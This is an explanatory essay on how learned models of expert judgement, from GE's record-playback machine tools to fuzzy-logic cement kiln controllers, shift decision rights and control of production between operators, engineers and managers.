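# How control of production changes when models of expert judgement run factory operations

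## Learned models of expert judgement and the rights that make up control

A learned model of expert judgement is a program that makes choices based on what experienced workers did, or said they would do, in given situations. Factories have used such programs since the 1940s to run machine tools, kilns, chemical processes and robots. One aim is to keep a skill after the people who have it retire. Whether or not anyone intends it, the programs also move choices from the person at the machine to other people, who build those choices into software earlier and somewhere else.

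An operator might run an evaporator, a vessel in which steam boils water off a sugar syrup, at a target of 70 °C. If the temperature climbs to 72 °C, the operator closes the steam valve from 50 per cent open to 46 per cent. The operator alone notices the rise, judges that it matters, chooses how far to move the valve and moves it. The operator will also have to explain the batch if the syrup scorches.

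In a second version, a program advises the operator. At 72 °C it recommends closing the valve by four points, and the operator types that in. The valve ends up in the same place, but this time the operator has agreed with a number, or failed to disagree with it, rather than chosen it. In the third version, a year later, the company connects the program's output directly to the valve, an arrangement engineers call a closed loop. The valve now closes by four points whether the operator is watching or busy with another unit. The syrup comes out the same in all three versions, but they differ in who chose the move, who could have stopped it, and what the operator can truthfully say about it afterwards.

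### Three ways to build the program

The obvious way to model an operator's judgement is for an engineer to interview the operator and turn the answers into if-then rules, such as "if the temperature is high and rising, close the valve a little." Fuzzy rules are one way to translate words like "a little" into numbers on a sliding scale. The main advantage of a rulebook is that the operator can read it and object to any rule that is wrong. But it can contain only what the operator can put into words, and people who are good at a job are often bad at describing it.

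Behaviour cloning skips the interview. It trains a model to give the same action as an expert in the same recorded situation. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, give the reason for doing so: experts can demonstrate a task even when they have no idea how to program it. Factories also tend to have the raw material lying about. Industrial production leaves abundant records of past operation, as Lin, Chen and colleagues note in *Facilitating Reinforcement Learning for Process Control Using Transfer Learning* (2024), and cloning amounts to fitting the pairs of state and action in them. The state is the set of readings at one moment, and the action is what the operator did about it. For a quantity such as a valve movement, a common measure of the fit is the average squared error:

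$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(u_i-\pi_\theta(x_i)\bigr)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the state at the $i$-th of $N$ logged moments, $u_i$ is the operator's move, and $\pi_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's move. Training adjusts $\theta$, the numbers inside the model, to make $L$ small.

Suppose the log records three moments when the syrup was 1, 2 and 3 degrees above target, and the operator closed the valve by 2, 4 and 5 points. The simplest model sets the closure to $k$ times the excess temperature, so $k$ is the only number to learn. With $k = 1.5$, the model predicts closures of 1.5, 3 and 4.5. The errors are 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and the loss is (0.25 + 1 + 0.25)/3 = 0.5. With $k = 2$, it predicts 2, 4 and 6, and the loss falls to 0.33. The best value is 25/14, about 1.79, with a loss of about 0.12. Training a neural network is the same kind of search for a low loss, with thousands or millions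 of numbers in place of $k$.

The formula measures only how closely the model agrees with the operator. It does not include syrup, steam bills or reasons for closing a valve, and a model must copy the operator's bad habits too to get a perfect score. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), notes that imitation does not in general aim to beat the expert and that a model can learn the flaws in the demonstrations it copies.

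Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error against a score that its designers set. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a pole hinged to a cart. The score is high when the pole stands upright and turns slowly and the cart stays near the middle of its track. The program pushes left, right or not at all, sometimes at random, and gradually learns which pushes raise the total. For the evaporator, a designer might award one point per kilogram of good syrup and deduct a tenth of a point per kilogram of steam. In setting that deduction, the designer decides how much quality to risk for a lower fuel bill, and the operator may never see that decision because it is written in the code.

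Random actions, harmless to a toy pole, would ruin batches on a working evaporator, which is one reason to train in a simulator. A controller that learned only from a score in a simulator is not a learned model of expert judgement, because no worker's choices went into it, but it is a useful contrast. The two approaches can be combined. Lin and colleagues suggest first cloning the behaviour recorded in the plant's logs, to give the controller a sensible start, and then refining it by reinforcement learning. Another method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the score that would explain the expert's behaviour.

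### Why a close copy can still go wrong

A low loss on the log does not guarantee a good shift at the valve. Cloning minimises the model's average error over the situations that the expert's behaviour produced. In operation, what counts is the average error over the situations that the model's own behaviour produces, and these drift apart as soon as the model does something the expert would not have done. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get:

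$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

$J$ is the total cost of $T$ decisions in a row, each with a cost between 0 and 1. $\pi^*$ is the expert, $\hat\pi$ is the copy, and $\varepsilon$ is the rate at which the copy disagrees with the expert in situations drawn from the expert's own work.

The copy has $T$ chances to slip, each with probability $\varepsilon$. After a slip, it may face readings that the expert never produced, so the log has no examples of how to respond. In the worst case it gets every remaining decision wrong, up to $T$ of them, which is why the bound grows with the square of $T$. With one decision a minute for an hour and an error rate of one in a hundred, the bound is 36 errors an hour, compared with 0.6 if slips stayed isolated.

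At the evaporator, the learned model might close the steam valve slightly less than an operator would until the syrup reaches ten degrees above target, which no operator ever allowed. At that point the model, with $k = 1.79$, closes the valve by 18 points because it extends a line fitted to three mild cases. An operator might well shut off the steam altogether.

The bound is a worst case that some problems do reach. Where a competent controller can recover from a mistake within a few steps, and the model has trained on the states it meets when running, the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. Ross and colleagues provide that training with a method called DAgger. Engineers train a model on the expert's log, let it run, and record the situations it reaches. They then ask the expert what to do in each one, add the answers to the data, train again, and repeat. Ross and colleagues tested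 the method on a kart-racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where a crash does no harm. In a factory, somebody has to run a half-trained model on a real process or a very good simulation of one. The expert also has to stay on and keep answering, so the method fits poorly with any plan to clone people just before they retire.

The squared bound suits choices from a list, where a copy can match the expert exactly, but a valve opening is a continuous quantity, so the copy is nearly always slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that in some systems a smooth, deterministic copy must make larger errors in operation than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even in a process that settles by itself after a disturbance. The proof uses two processes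 that can't be distinguished from the available data but need different corrections, so a copy may apply the correction that steadies one process to the other, which it destabilizes. In a simulation designed to have this difficulty, a controller that did nothing had larger errors than the learned controllers at first but smaller errors than all of them by the end.

Simchowitz and colleagues found that the problem shrinks when a model commits to several moves at a time, a technique called action chunking, and that plain cloning works when the expert's data cover a wide enough range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines both remedies, on the ground that a better learning procedure alone cannot remove the exponential growth in error. Wide coverage is harder for a factory to achieve, because a well-run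 evaporator stays within a degree or two of its target for most of the year. The best operators therefore probably leave the least data on how to recover when the process drifts far from its target.

### What the log leaves out

Even a log with plenty of spread contains only what somebody measured. An operator might find the syrup at 71 °C on two evenings. On Monday the operator smells caramel and closes the valve by ten points. On Tuesday there is no smell, and the operator leaves the valve alone. The log shows the same temperature both times, with a valve change of 10 on Monday and 0 on Tuesday. A model that minimises squared error on these two entries would predict 5, which the operator chose on neither evening. Osa and colleagues treat such gaps as a difference in observability between expert and learner. The same gap would arise if the operator responded to the rattle of a failing pump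 and there was no microphone to record it.

A decision to wait leaves even less of a record. If an operator studies a rising trend for ten minutes and decides not to act, the log contains no control actions for that period, just as it would if the operator had been away from the controls.

An engineer could install a smell sensor and add a button for "I looked and decided to wait". But the operator could not supply some of what is missing even if asked. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called this tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that a skilled person uses but cannot fully put into words. *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* quotes his best-known statement of it, from *The Tacit Dimension*: "we can know more than we can tell". *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) gives everyday examples. We recognise one face among a million but usually cannot tell how. A cyclist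 who starts to tip over steers into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. Hardly any cyclist knows this formula, and memorising it would not help anyone stay upright.

Polanyi concluded that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge. For example, someone who memorises a driving manual without ever having seen a car must still sit at the wheel and connect the words to the pedals, and thinks less about the text as the skill grows. If Polanyi was right, a rulebook written from interviews works best for someone who already partly knows the job, and a computer running the rules lacks that background.

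Cloning partly gets round this. Polanyi describes an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock when those syllables appeared, yet could not say which syllables they were. A program fitted to the subjects' reactions could have identified the shock syllables without anybody's help. But it would also have needed a record of the syllables, and a plant log may lack the equivalent record of the cues an operator responded to. Cloning also does not put the knowledge into words. The operator could not fully explain the move, and the engineers who own the trained network often cannot explain it either.

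### What it means to control production

A skill that only the operator has also gives the operator bargaining power. Labour process theory, the sociological tradition that studies how managers and workers contest control over work, treats such knowledge as part of the contest. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) sets out the three elements of control from Richard Edwards's *Contested Terrain* (1979), a classic of that tradition. Direction means specifying what needs doing, in what order and time, and how accurately. Evaluation means reviewing the work to correct mistakes and identify who is falling short. Discipline means punishing and rewarding workers to get them to cooperate. Edwards also expected workers to push back and sometimes to change the terms.

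Employers exercised this kind of control through machinery long before anyone trained a model. An assembly line, for example, directs workers by setting their pace. Kellogg and colleagues argue that algorithms extend employers' control through six mechanisms: recommending and restricting to direct workers, recording and rating to evaluate them, and replacing and rewarding to discipline them. The recommendation on the evaporator screen shows the operator what to do and creates a record of whether the operator did it.

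Edwards's terms cover control over workers, but they are too coarse to describe what happens when a company connects a program to a valve. Splitting control into six decision rights, which different people can hold, makes that easier to describe.

| Decision right | What its holder settles | At the evaporator |
|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | What counts as a good result | How much steam to spend for better syrup |
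| Set the limits | What the process must never do | Never above 80 °C; an interlock, a fixed safety device, shuts off the steam |
| Choose the action | The next move within the limits | Close the valve by four points |
| Override | Whether to reject, stop or replace the system's choice | Switch to manual and leave the valve alone |
| Change the model | What data and settings it uses, and when to retrain or retire it | Retrain on last winter's log |
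| Assign blame or credit | Who answers for the result | Who explains the scorched batch, and who gets the bonus |

Control engineers already distinguish between the items in the first half of the table. In Schoellig and colleagues' formulation, an objective specifies what to achieve, constraints specify what to avoid, and a policy turns readings into moves. Those equations do not cover override, changes to the model or blame. These depend on job descriptions, software permissions, contracts and law, and a project team can easily leave them vague.

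Setting the goal, setting the limits and choosing the action are all part of what Edwards calls direction, while assigning blame or credit covers evaluation and discipline. The right to override gives workers an official way to resist. The right to change the model is the least familiar of the six and may be the most powerful, since one round of retraining redirects every later shift. Who can exercise it depends partly on how the model was built. An operator can propose an amendment to a written rule, but changing a cloned network requires someone to choose new data and retrain it, and that person is rarely the operator.

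### From advice to unattended action

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a scale of automation in 1978 in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. It has ten levels. At the bottom the human does the whole job, and at the top the computer decides everything, including whether to tell the human. Four rungs are enough for most factory cases:

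- **Advice.** The program suggests a move, and the operator decides what to do and does it.
- **Approval.** The program prepares the move and carries it out only if the operator agrees.
- **Action with a veto.** The program moves the valve unless the operator stops it in time.
- **Unattended action.** The program moves the valve and nobody has to be watching.

Advice and approval keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must enter or approve each action. Action with a veto is a form of supervisory control, in which a person watches an automatic system and steps in when needed. Moving from approval to a veto reverses what happens when the operator does nothing. If a distracted operator misses a proposed change to a valve, the change goes ahead under a veto but not under approval.

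The ladder describes who picks and releases the action, but not who sets the goal or retrains the model, so two plants on the same rung can distribute control quite differently. It also describes the official arrangement, which may differ from the one used in practice. Economists distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision and often lies with whoever has the information. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole formalised the distinction mathematically in 1997.

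An operator who must approve 200 recommendations in a shift, with no time to check them, has formal authority over every one, but real authority has largely passed to the program and the people who maintain it. Conversely, if the engineers who own the model cannot judge a batch without asking the operator about the smell, the operator keeps a good deal of real authority over a valve that the program officially controls. The value of the evaporator's manual switch depends on how likely the operator is to notice trouble before the syrup scorches, and on how operators are treated if they use the switch and turn out to be wrong.

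## Record-playback machine tools at General Electric, 1946 onward

In 1946 two young engineers at General Electric (GE) in Schenectady, New York, began building record-playback, a control system that could make a machine tool repeat a skilled worker's movements. A machine tool, such as a lathe or a milling machine, cuts a metal workpiece to shape. A machinist traditionally steers it with cranks and levers and judges the cut by hand, ear and eye. The historian David Noble describes the GE system in *Forces of Production* (2011, first published in 1984).

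The machinist made a first part in the usual way while the equipment recorded the machine's movements on magnetic tape. The tape stored each distance as a shift in an electrical signal's phase, which is how far its wave runs ahead of or behind a reference wave. To make the next part, a less skilled worker loaded a new piece of metal and started the tape, and motors repeated the recorded movements. GE had a working version by 1947, accurate to a thousandth of an inch. The engineers did the machining for the demonstrations themselves. Lowell Holmes, who led the project, later recalled that nobody told the union about it.

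The tape held only a list of positions for the machine to move to in order. Unlike a cloned controller, it took no account of current readings. If the tip of a lathe tool wore back by 0.002 inches after the recording, the machine would still move the tool holder to the same place. The tip would stop 0.002 inches short, and the shaft would come out 0.004 inches too thick, because the error counts on both sides. A machinist would measure the shaft and move the tool in.

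Holmes's colleague Lawrence Peaslee thought it an advantage that the tape also preserved the small corrections for wear that machinists make without thinking. But a correction that was right for the first part is wrong for a later one if the tool is in a different state. Noble adds that rough castings, changes of temperature and different batches of metal could also spoil a replay, and that most of the designers gave them little thought. Because record-playback captured only what a skilled person did once, and not what that person would have done with a different piece of metal, it was a forerunner of learned models of expert judgement rather than an example of one.

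The inventors of record-playback did not set out to protect the machinists' craft. Holmes's boss, Harry Palmer, saw it as a way to copy the work of a few outstanding machinists, so that the company could hire lower-paid people to run the machines.

### A path written in the office

Numerical control drove the same kind of motors from a tape that no machinist had made. John Parsons, who manufactured helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949 and passed most of the research to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which demonstrated a milling machine in 1952. *Social Choice in Machine Design* (Noble, 1979) describes how a programmer turned the blueprint into geometry, the geometry into a path for the cutter, and the path into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. Numerical control differs from learned models of expert judgement because no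 worker's choices went into the tape.

The arithmetic was laborious. A programmer might want to cut a quarter-circle with a radius of one inch from short straight moves, staying within a thousandth of an inch of the true curve. The largest gap between an arc of radius $r$ and a straight cut across it is

$$r\left(1-\cos\frac{\theta}{2}\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle that the cut spans. Seventeen equal moves leave a gap slightly over the limit, so the job takes eighteen, and somebody has to calculate where each one ends. With record-playback, a machinist could have traced a template around the same curve and done no sums at all.

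| Decision right | Record-playback design | Numerical control design |
|---|---|---|
| Set the goal and the limits | Engineers, through the drawing and its tolerances | The same engineers |
| Choose the action | The machinist, while cutting the first part | The programmer, before anyone cuts metal |
| Override | Little or no provision during replay | Little or no provision |
| Change the program | A machinist records a new tape | A programmer writes a new tape |

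Neither design settled who would answer for a bad part, and that became a sore point once numerical control reached the shop floor.

### Why GE stopped recording machinists

GE shelved record-playback around 1950 and moved to numerical control. Noble argues that managers preferred the newer method partly because it took control of the machine away from machinists. Managers had reason to want that control, because a strike in January 1946 had closed every GE plant in the country, and machinists led the union that won it. Machinists also practised pacing, holding output to a rate they set among themselves.

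Much of the evidence comes from people who worked on both systems. Earl Troup of GE's Industrial Applications Group told Noble that record-playback left speeds, number of cuts and output with the machinist, whereas numerical control put management in charge. Several GE people remembered an engineer from a machine tool company saying, "Do what I say, not what I do." Noble interprets the remark as two complaints about record-playback, that a recording could never beat the best machinist and that managers wanted the machine to follow their instructions rather than their workers' habits.

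These are memories, some thirty years old, and the Air Force had destroyed vital records before Noble began his research. A little evidence from the period supports them. GE's manual for a later tape control at first explained how to record a tape at the machine. The company then deleted that section, although the equipment could still record. A designer of numerical control systems complained at the time that manual programming left speeds and the order of operations to the people on the floor. In 1968 Erik Christenson, a consultant to Britain's Trades Union Congress, found that machinists kept their old rate of pay and control of automatic machines only where they programmed by recording or by other manual methods.

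Harry Braverman had supplied a theory for all this in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), the book that revived labour process theory. As *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) explains, the theory starts from the fact that an employer buys a worker's capacity to work by the hour but profits only from the work actually done. A worker who understands the job better than the manager has a large say in how much work that is. Braverman argued that managers gain control over this by separating conception from execution, taking over the planning and leaving workers to carry out the steps. *Real Subsumption and AI* (Mikamoto, 2026) traces this argument to three principles that Braverman found in Frederick Taylor's scientific management. Managers detach the process from workers' skills, move the planning into their own hands, and use the resulting monopoly of knowledge to dictate each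 step.

Numerical control fits the thesis almost literally, with conception in the programming office and execution at the machine. Record-playback fits it only partially, because the machinist both planned and made the first part, while whoever ran the tape afterwards only carried out that plan. On Noble's account, machinists would have kept their power because every new or altered part needed a new recording.

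### Other explanations

It is hard to treat control as the main cause because the Air Force wanted parts that nobody could record. New aircraft had wing sections and engine blades that required a cutter to move along four or five axes together, and a machinist could not demonstrate such a cut by hand. Noble concedes this, and also that numerical control promised bigger savings on templates and fixtures, the devices that hold a part in place. In GE's demonstrations, the motors introduced small errors during both recording and playback, and the system was unfinished. Holmes himself said that no one wanted it. GE sold controls only to companies that built machine tools, so the small workshops that might have liked the system probably never heard of it.

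The Air Force also funded numerical control, spending at least $62 million on it between 1949 and 1959 and undertaking to pay for more than 100 machines in its contractors' factories. Hamilton (1997), in a thesis on British automation, describes four British projects of the mid-1950s that developed automatic controllers for machine tools without such a customer. The expected market failed to appear, and the firms abandoned all four. British managers presumably wanted control as much as American managers did, so that desire was not enough to sell the machines.

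Military demand therefore explains the rise of numerical control better than Noble's account of managers' motives does. It explains less well why GE stopped offering the recording function on ordinary two- and three-axis machines. Noble estimates that machinists could already do more than 90 per cent of metalworking jobs. For those jobs, managers' dislike of depending on machinists is plausibly part of the reason, but the evidence does not show how large a part.

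Michael Burawoy, a sociologist who studied a machine shop in the 1970s, raised a different objection to Braverman. He thought managers could not force machinists to produce, because the machinists controlled their machines, so managers relied on consent. As Qin and Cheon explain, workers treated the piece-rate system, which paid them by the part, as a game called "making out", in which they tried to beat the quota for money, recognition and some relief from the job. Playing it gave them a reason to cooperate with management's aims. If Burawoy was right, a firm can let machinists decide how to do the work and still get its output, so it has less need to take over their skill than Braverman supposed.

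Even numerical control did not determine who wrote the programs. Kelley (1990), in *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization*, examined what distinguished workplaces that let blue-collar workers program their machines from those that did not. The data came from a 1986–87 national survey of production managers at a random sample of factories in 21 industries, stratified by size. Kelley used logistic regression to estimate how four groups of conditions raised or lowered the odds that workers programmed: technical and economic pressures, the firm's internal job ladders, the institutions that govern relations between labour and management, and the wider organisation. The same type of machine came with both arrangements, which counts against a simple version of Braverman's argument. But the survey relied on managers' answers, and it offers little evidence about why GE dropped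 record-playback nearly forty years earlier.

In an exchange in the *New York Review of Books*, Kuttner and Fallows also resisted the idea that numerical control generally deskills. Kuttner, who ran a tooling company in Michigan, estimated that big aerospace-style bureaucracies accounted for under 10 per cent of installations and said that machinists in small job shops gained skill from the new machines. He had an interest in thinking so, but his point about size is fair, because a shop with a handful of people has no separate office where programming can be kept from the machinists. Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, admired the history but thought its general claim about automation was overstated.

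### The pilot program at Lynn

At its aircraft engine factory in Lynn, Massachusetts, GE tried handing some decisions back to workers. The factory's lathes ran on numerical control, not a learned model, so this is another contrast case. GE at first paid the operators less than workers on conventional lathes, on the theory that the tape removed the need for thought. But Noble reports that when operators tried out a program for a new part, the chance of an error was above 90 per cent. They used override controls to change the cutting speed and the rate at which the tool advanced, which saved parts and let them set the pace of work.

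Management judged the machines by "tape time", the share of time they ran under the tape, and aimed for 80 per cent. Operators lowered the figure if they stepped in to save a part and produced scrap if they stood back, and managers blamed them in both cases. One engineer drew up a plan to lock the overrides, but GE never carried it out. A 28-day strike in 1965 won the operators the same basic rate as their colleagues on conventional lathes, but scrap and staff turnover stayed high.

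In autumn 1968 GE began its Pilot Program with seven lathes and 21 operators. The operators had no foreman, chose when to take lunch and earned a 10 per cent bonus. They helped programmers correct tapes, helped repair the fixtures and inspected their own first parts. From June 1970 they also scheduled the work and could refuse badly made parts from other departments. In 1971 GE extended the scheme to about 60 people. The company's training course did not cover how to write or edit a program, and although operators could point out mistakes in a tape, only office staff had the right to change it.

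It is impossible to say whether the scheme paid for itself. Its manager, Austin De Groat, calculated a net saving of $190,000 in 1970, while another manager put the cost at $800,000 a year in 1974, with little benefit. A visiting General Motors vice president reported less scrap and rework. GE told the union that it saw no significant fall in labour costs and no improvement in quality or machine use. Nobody had recorded a proper baseline, the products kept changing, and GE still counted tape time.

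In May 1971 a corporate manager asked Lynn whether the company was paying too much, and what the long-range implications were of delegating management's responsibilities to hourly workers, especially in a unionised plant. The union wanted to extend the program, including the bonus, to conventional machines. GE brought the foremen back in 1974, gave notice in February 1975 that it would end the program, and phased out the last of the bonus by 1979. Scrap, absences and stoppages rose again.

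Noble's conclusion that GE knowingly gave up profitable production to keep its power goes further than the evidence, because a bonus that spread across the company's pay structure would have been a real expense, and GE could not tell what it was getting in return. It is safer to conclude that operators held real authority because they knew when a tape would ruin a part, but that GE always kept formal authority and could withdraw their discretion on thirty days' notice. One former operator thought that management ended the program once it had learned from the people on the floor how to get the best from the machines.

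### The argument over machine learning

Labour process scholars writing in 2026 disagree about whether machine learning continues this history or changes it. Mikamoto argues that it changes managers' role. Taylor's managers had to extract what workers knew, and workers resisted. An AI system gathers the same knowledge as data as they work, so Mikamoto expects it to meet no resistance and to make managers less necessary. Mikamoto's examples include Nichirei Foods, a Japanese frozen-food company whose system assigns staff to production lines based on past plans and decisions, and the brewer Kirin, whose AI system plans production using the know-how of skilled workers, who ordinarily take a decade or more to train.

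The Kirin case doesn't fit the argument well. The company built the system by interviewing skilled workers at each factory, and people can hold things back in an interview. Managers at both firms also still use the plans the software produces. Software now chooses the actions that experienced staff used to choose, but the examples don't show managers losing the right to set the goal or replace the model.

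Anderson, Ling and Brophy (2026), in *Introduction*, summarise Robert Ovetz's argument in the same journal issue that generative AI and online teaching platforms in universities move control over courses to managers outside the faculty and increase the number of managers. Universities and breweries may differ in this respect. Lynn looks more like the universities Ovetz describes, because taking decisions away from operators there meant employing programmers, planners and foremen to make them.

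Writers also disagree about the remedy. Qin and Cheon, who write for people who design computer systems, think Braverman's work points towards tools that reunite planning with doing. Mikamoto doubts that owning the knowledge in the system would be enough for workers, because production for profit has already shaped what counts as knowledge. Anderson and colleagues want the theory to serve working-class struggle and oppose scholars who would treat it as neutral social science. That commitment is a reason to look for evidence from factories as well as from theory, though it does not make their claims false.

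With record-playback, GE would have needed a machinist again for every new part, because a tape could not produce a shape that nobody had cut. A model trained on thousands of decisions can produce an answer for a situation that is not in its records, so a firm may need its experts less often. How much bargaining power the experts keep depends on how often those answers are wrong and whether anyone else in the plant can tell.

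## Cement kilns run by rules taken from operators

A cement kiln is a long, slightly tilted steel tube that turns once or twice a minute. Limestone, clay and sand enter at the upper end and take three or four hours to travel towards a flame at the lower end, where they form hard lumps called clinker. In the 1970s L. P. Holmblad and J.-J. Østergaard, engineers at the Danish cement-plant supplier F. L. Smidth, wrote a program that ran kilns on operators' rules of thumb. The program responded to the state of the kiln at each moment, unlike General Electric's tape, so it counts as a learned model of expert judgement.

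### Why kilns needed experienced people

Control engineers had been trying to automate kilns since process computers appeared in the mid-1960s. The first attempts used mathematical models of the kiln, but none became good enough to sell, according to a later F. L. Smidth patent, *Method of controlling a rotary kiln during start-up* (Ostergaard and Gadeberg, 1990). *Intelligent control system of an industrial lime kiln process* (Järvensivu, Saari and Jämsä-Jounela, 2001) gives a similar history, in which models built from the physics of the kiln worked fairly well in simulation, but hardly any were accurate enough to run a real kiln.

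UNIDO's *Kiln Control* (1980), a seminar paper by an F. L. Smidth engineer, explains why cement kilns are hard to control. Heat flow through a long kiln is hard to describe in equations, and harsh conditions at the inlet make the gas hard to sample. Nobody can directly measure what is happening in the burning zone, where the clinker forms, and they can infer it from the clinker's quality only after a long delay.

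Operators therefore relied on indirect signs. They looked through the dust to see whether the clinker was turning over steadily or sliding in jerks like a solid cake. They tracked the torque needed to turn the kiln, which rises when the burning zone gets hotter because the clinker then lies at a steeper angle. Every hour someone weighed a litre of clinker, and frequent tests for free lime (lime that had not combined with the other ingredients) showed whether the kiln was too cool.

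The signs had exceptions. A fast drop in torque usually means that the burning zone is cooling, but it can also mean that the clinker has melted, in which case more fuel would make things worse. If part of the coating inside the kiln breaks away, the operator has to ignore the torque until a new coating settles. Osofisan and Esara (2006), in *Fuzzy Logic Controller as Modeling Tool for the Burning Process*, report that operators have to consider up to 20 variables every 3 to 12 minutes, along with how those variables have changed over the past one to four hours.

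### From a steam engine to a kiln

Jantzen's *Fuzzy Supervisory Control* (1998), which includes material by Østergaard, traces the F. L. Smidth design to two sources. One was a 1974 experiment in which Ebrahim Mamdani and Sedrak Assilian controlled a steam engine with if-then rules and fuzzy logic, a kind of mathematics in which a statement such as "the pressure is high" can be partly true. The other was a 1972 textbook for kiln operators by Peray and Waddell, which set out numbered cases. In case 11, the temperatures are fine but oxygen is low, and the operator should reduce the fuel slightly. In case 14, everything is fine and the operator should do nothing, though the textbook adds a warning against overconfidence.

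The textbook suited fuzzy logic because it already used words such as "low", "OK" and "slightly". It also had a column giving the reason for each action, which an if-then rule does not include. Fuzzy logic was first tried on a cement kiln in 1978, and F. L. Smidth began selling its system in 1980.

The first rules therefore drew heavily on a book about kilns in general. Other projects took their rules from people at a particular plant. In 1993, engineers at a Finnish pulp mill, which used a similar kiln to recover lime, wrote rules based on interviews with the mill's operators. Osofisan and Esara took the rules for a simulated Nigerian kiln from one operator with 15 years' experience. Both projects were much smaller than a later one at the chemical company Daicel, which recorded 8.4 million decisions. Rules from a general textbook may not fit a particular kiln, and a single operator may have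 habits that colleagues on the next shift would reject.

### One step of fuzzy control

The UNIDO paper describes a simplified controller with two inputs, free lime and the trend in torque. Free lime can be high, OK or low, and torque can be rising, steady or falling, so there are nine possible situations. A rule for each one specifies a change in fuel. The computer takes readings every ten seconds and assesses the situation every ten minutes, but it corrects the fuel less often.

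Suppose free lime is 1.1 per cent and torque is drifting slowly down. Fuzzy logic uses curves to give each reading a membership value between 0 and 1 for each descriptive word, such as "high" or "OK", whereas ordinary logic would class 1.1 per cent as either high or not high. Here free lime is "high" to degree 0.85 and "OK" to degree 0.07, while torque is "steady" to degree 0.75 and "falling" to degree 0.08. The values for one reading need not add up to 1.

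Two rules do most of the work:

| Rule | Membership values | Strength | Full change in fuel | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If free lime is high and torque is steady, add a little fuel | 0.85 and 0.75 | 0.75 | +150 litres an hour | +113 |
| If free lime is high and torque is falling, add a lot of fuel | 0.85 and 0.08 | 0.08 | +300 litres an hour | +24 |

A rule is only as strong as its weaker condition. The computer multiplies each rule's strength by its full change in fuel and adds up the results:

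$$\Delta F=\sum_i \min(a_i,b_i)\,f_i$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two membership values for rule $i$, and $f_i$ is its full change in fuel. The two rules in the table add 137 litres an hour. A third rule, which applies when free lime is OK and torque is falling, adds 11, and the other six add nothing. The computer therefore raises the fuel by 148 litres an hour and adjusts the draught to match.

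### Who decided what "slightly low" meant

An operator might describe 1.21 per cent oxygen as slightly low, but a program can use that description only after somebody has attached numbers to it. In an example that Ostergaard and Gadeberg reproduce from Holmblad and Østergaard's 1982 article, the normal value is 1.6 per cent and the scale runs from 0.7 to 3.0. On that scale, 1.21 per cent is "low" to degree 0.42 and "OK" to degree 0.99, and the program cuts the coal feed by 0.105 tonnes an hour.

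The three numbers for the scale appear on one line of code, in a programming language that F. L. Smidth developed. Another line limits how much any single rule can add or remove to half a tonne an hour. An engineer could change how the kiln ran by editing these lines, without altering the wording of the operators' rules. A reading of 1.21 per cent lies 43 per cent of the way from the normal value to the bottom of the scale. If the engineer moved the bottom from 0.7 to 1.0, for example, the same reading would lie 65 per cent of the way down, and the program would cut the coal by more.

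Operators therefore could not check the rules just by reading them. An operator could agree with "if oxygen is low, reduce the coal" and still think the program reduced it far too soon. To show why, the operator would need to see the scale as well as the rule, and would need an engineer's help or permission to edit the code to change the scale.

Engineers also wrote the goals into the software. Jantzen describes F. L. Smidth's second-generation controller, in which designers rank aims such as stable operation, good clinker and low fuel consumption. The program measures how far the kiln is from meeting each aim, as a number $e$ whose size runs from 0 (fully met) to 1. It then multiplies the actions for every lower-ranked aim by $1-|e|$. If stability comes first with $e = 0.6$ and quality second with $e = 0.5$, the program multiplies its fuel-saving actions by 0.4 × 0.5, so it makes only a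 fifth of the adjustment that saving fuel alone would require.

The right ranking of aims depends on the business as well as the kiln. Jantzen points out that saving fuel matters less in countries where fuel is cheap. Operators running a kiln by hand had to balance the same aims, and they may have done so in different ways.

### Consistency at Oregon Portland Cement

Oregon Portland Cement installed a fuzzy controller on a 1,500-ton-a-day kiln at Durkee, Oregon, in March and April 1982. Sheridan and Skjøth (1984) report in *Automatic Kiln Control at Oregon Portland Cement Company's Durkee Plant* that decisions became more consistent and depended less on each operator's philosophy of control, which they considered a benefit. After about six months they estimated that the kiln was using 3 to 4 per cent less fuel. They also saw signs of savings of up to 50 per cent on its lining bricks.

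The savings on bricks are plausible, since overheating damages the lining, but six months is a short time to judge them. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from consistency. The controller relied on a measurement of nitric oxide in the exhaust gas, which Sheridan and Skjøth had linked statistically to the weight of the clinker. According to the UNIDO paper, operators at other plants were already using nitrogen oxide readings to detect changes in the burning zone very quickly. Operators at Durkee might have saved some of the fuel without the controller if they had used the same readings.

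Operators may differ because one is making a mistake or because one is responding to something the instruments miss. A single set of rules removes both kinds of difference. It also settles disagreements between shifts in favour of whoever approves the rules.

### What the operators did afterwards

F. L. Smidth made modest claims for the program at first. The UNIDO paper says that the computer was "certainly not any better" than an experienced operator but could take over much of the dull routine. By 1990 Ostergaard and Gadeberg reported that the system usually controlled a kiln for 85 to 90 per cent of the time. If a kiln ran for 8,000 hours a year, operators would still control it for 800 to 1,200 of them.

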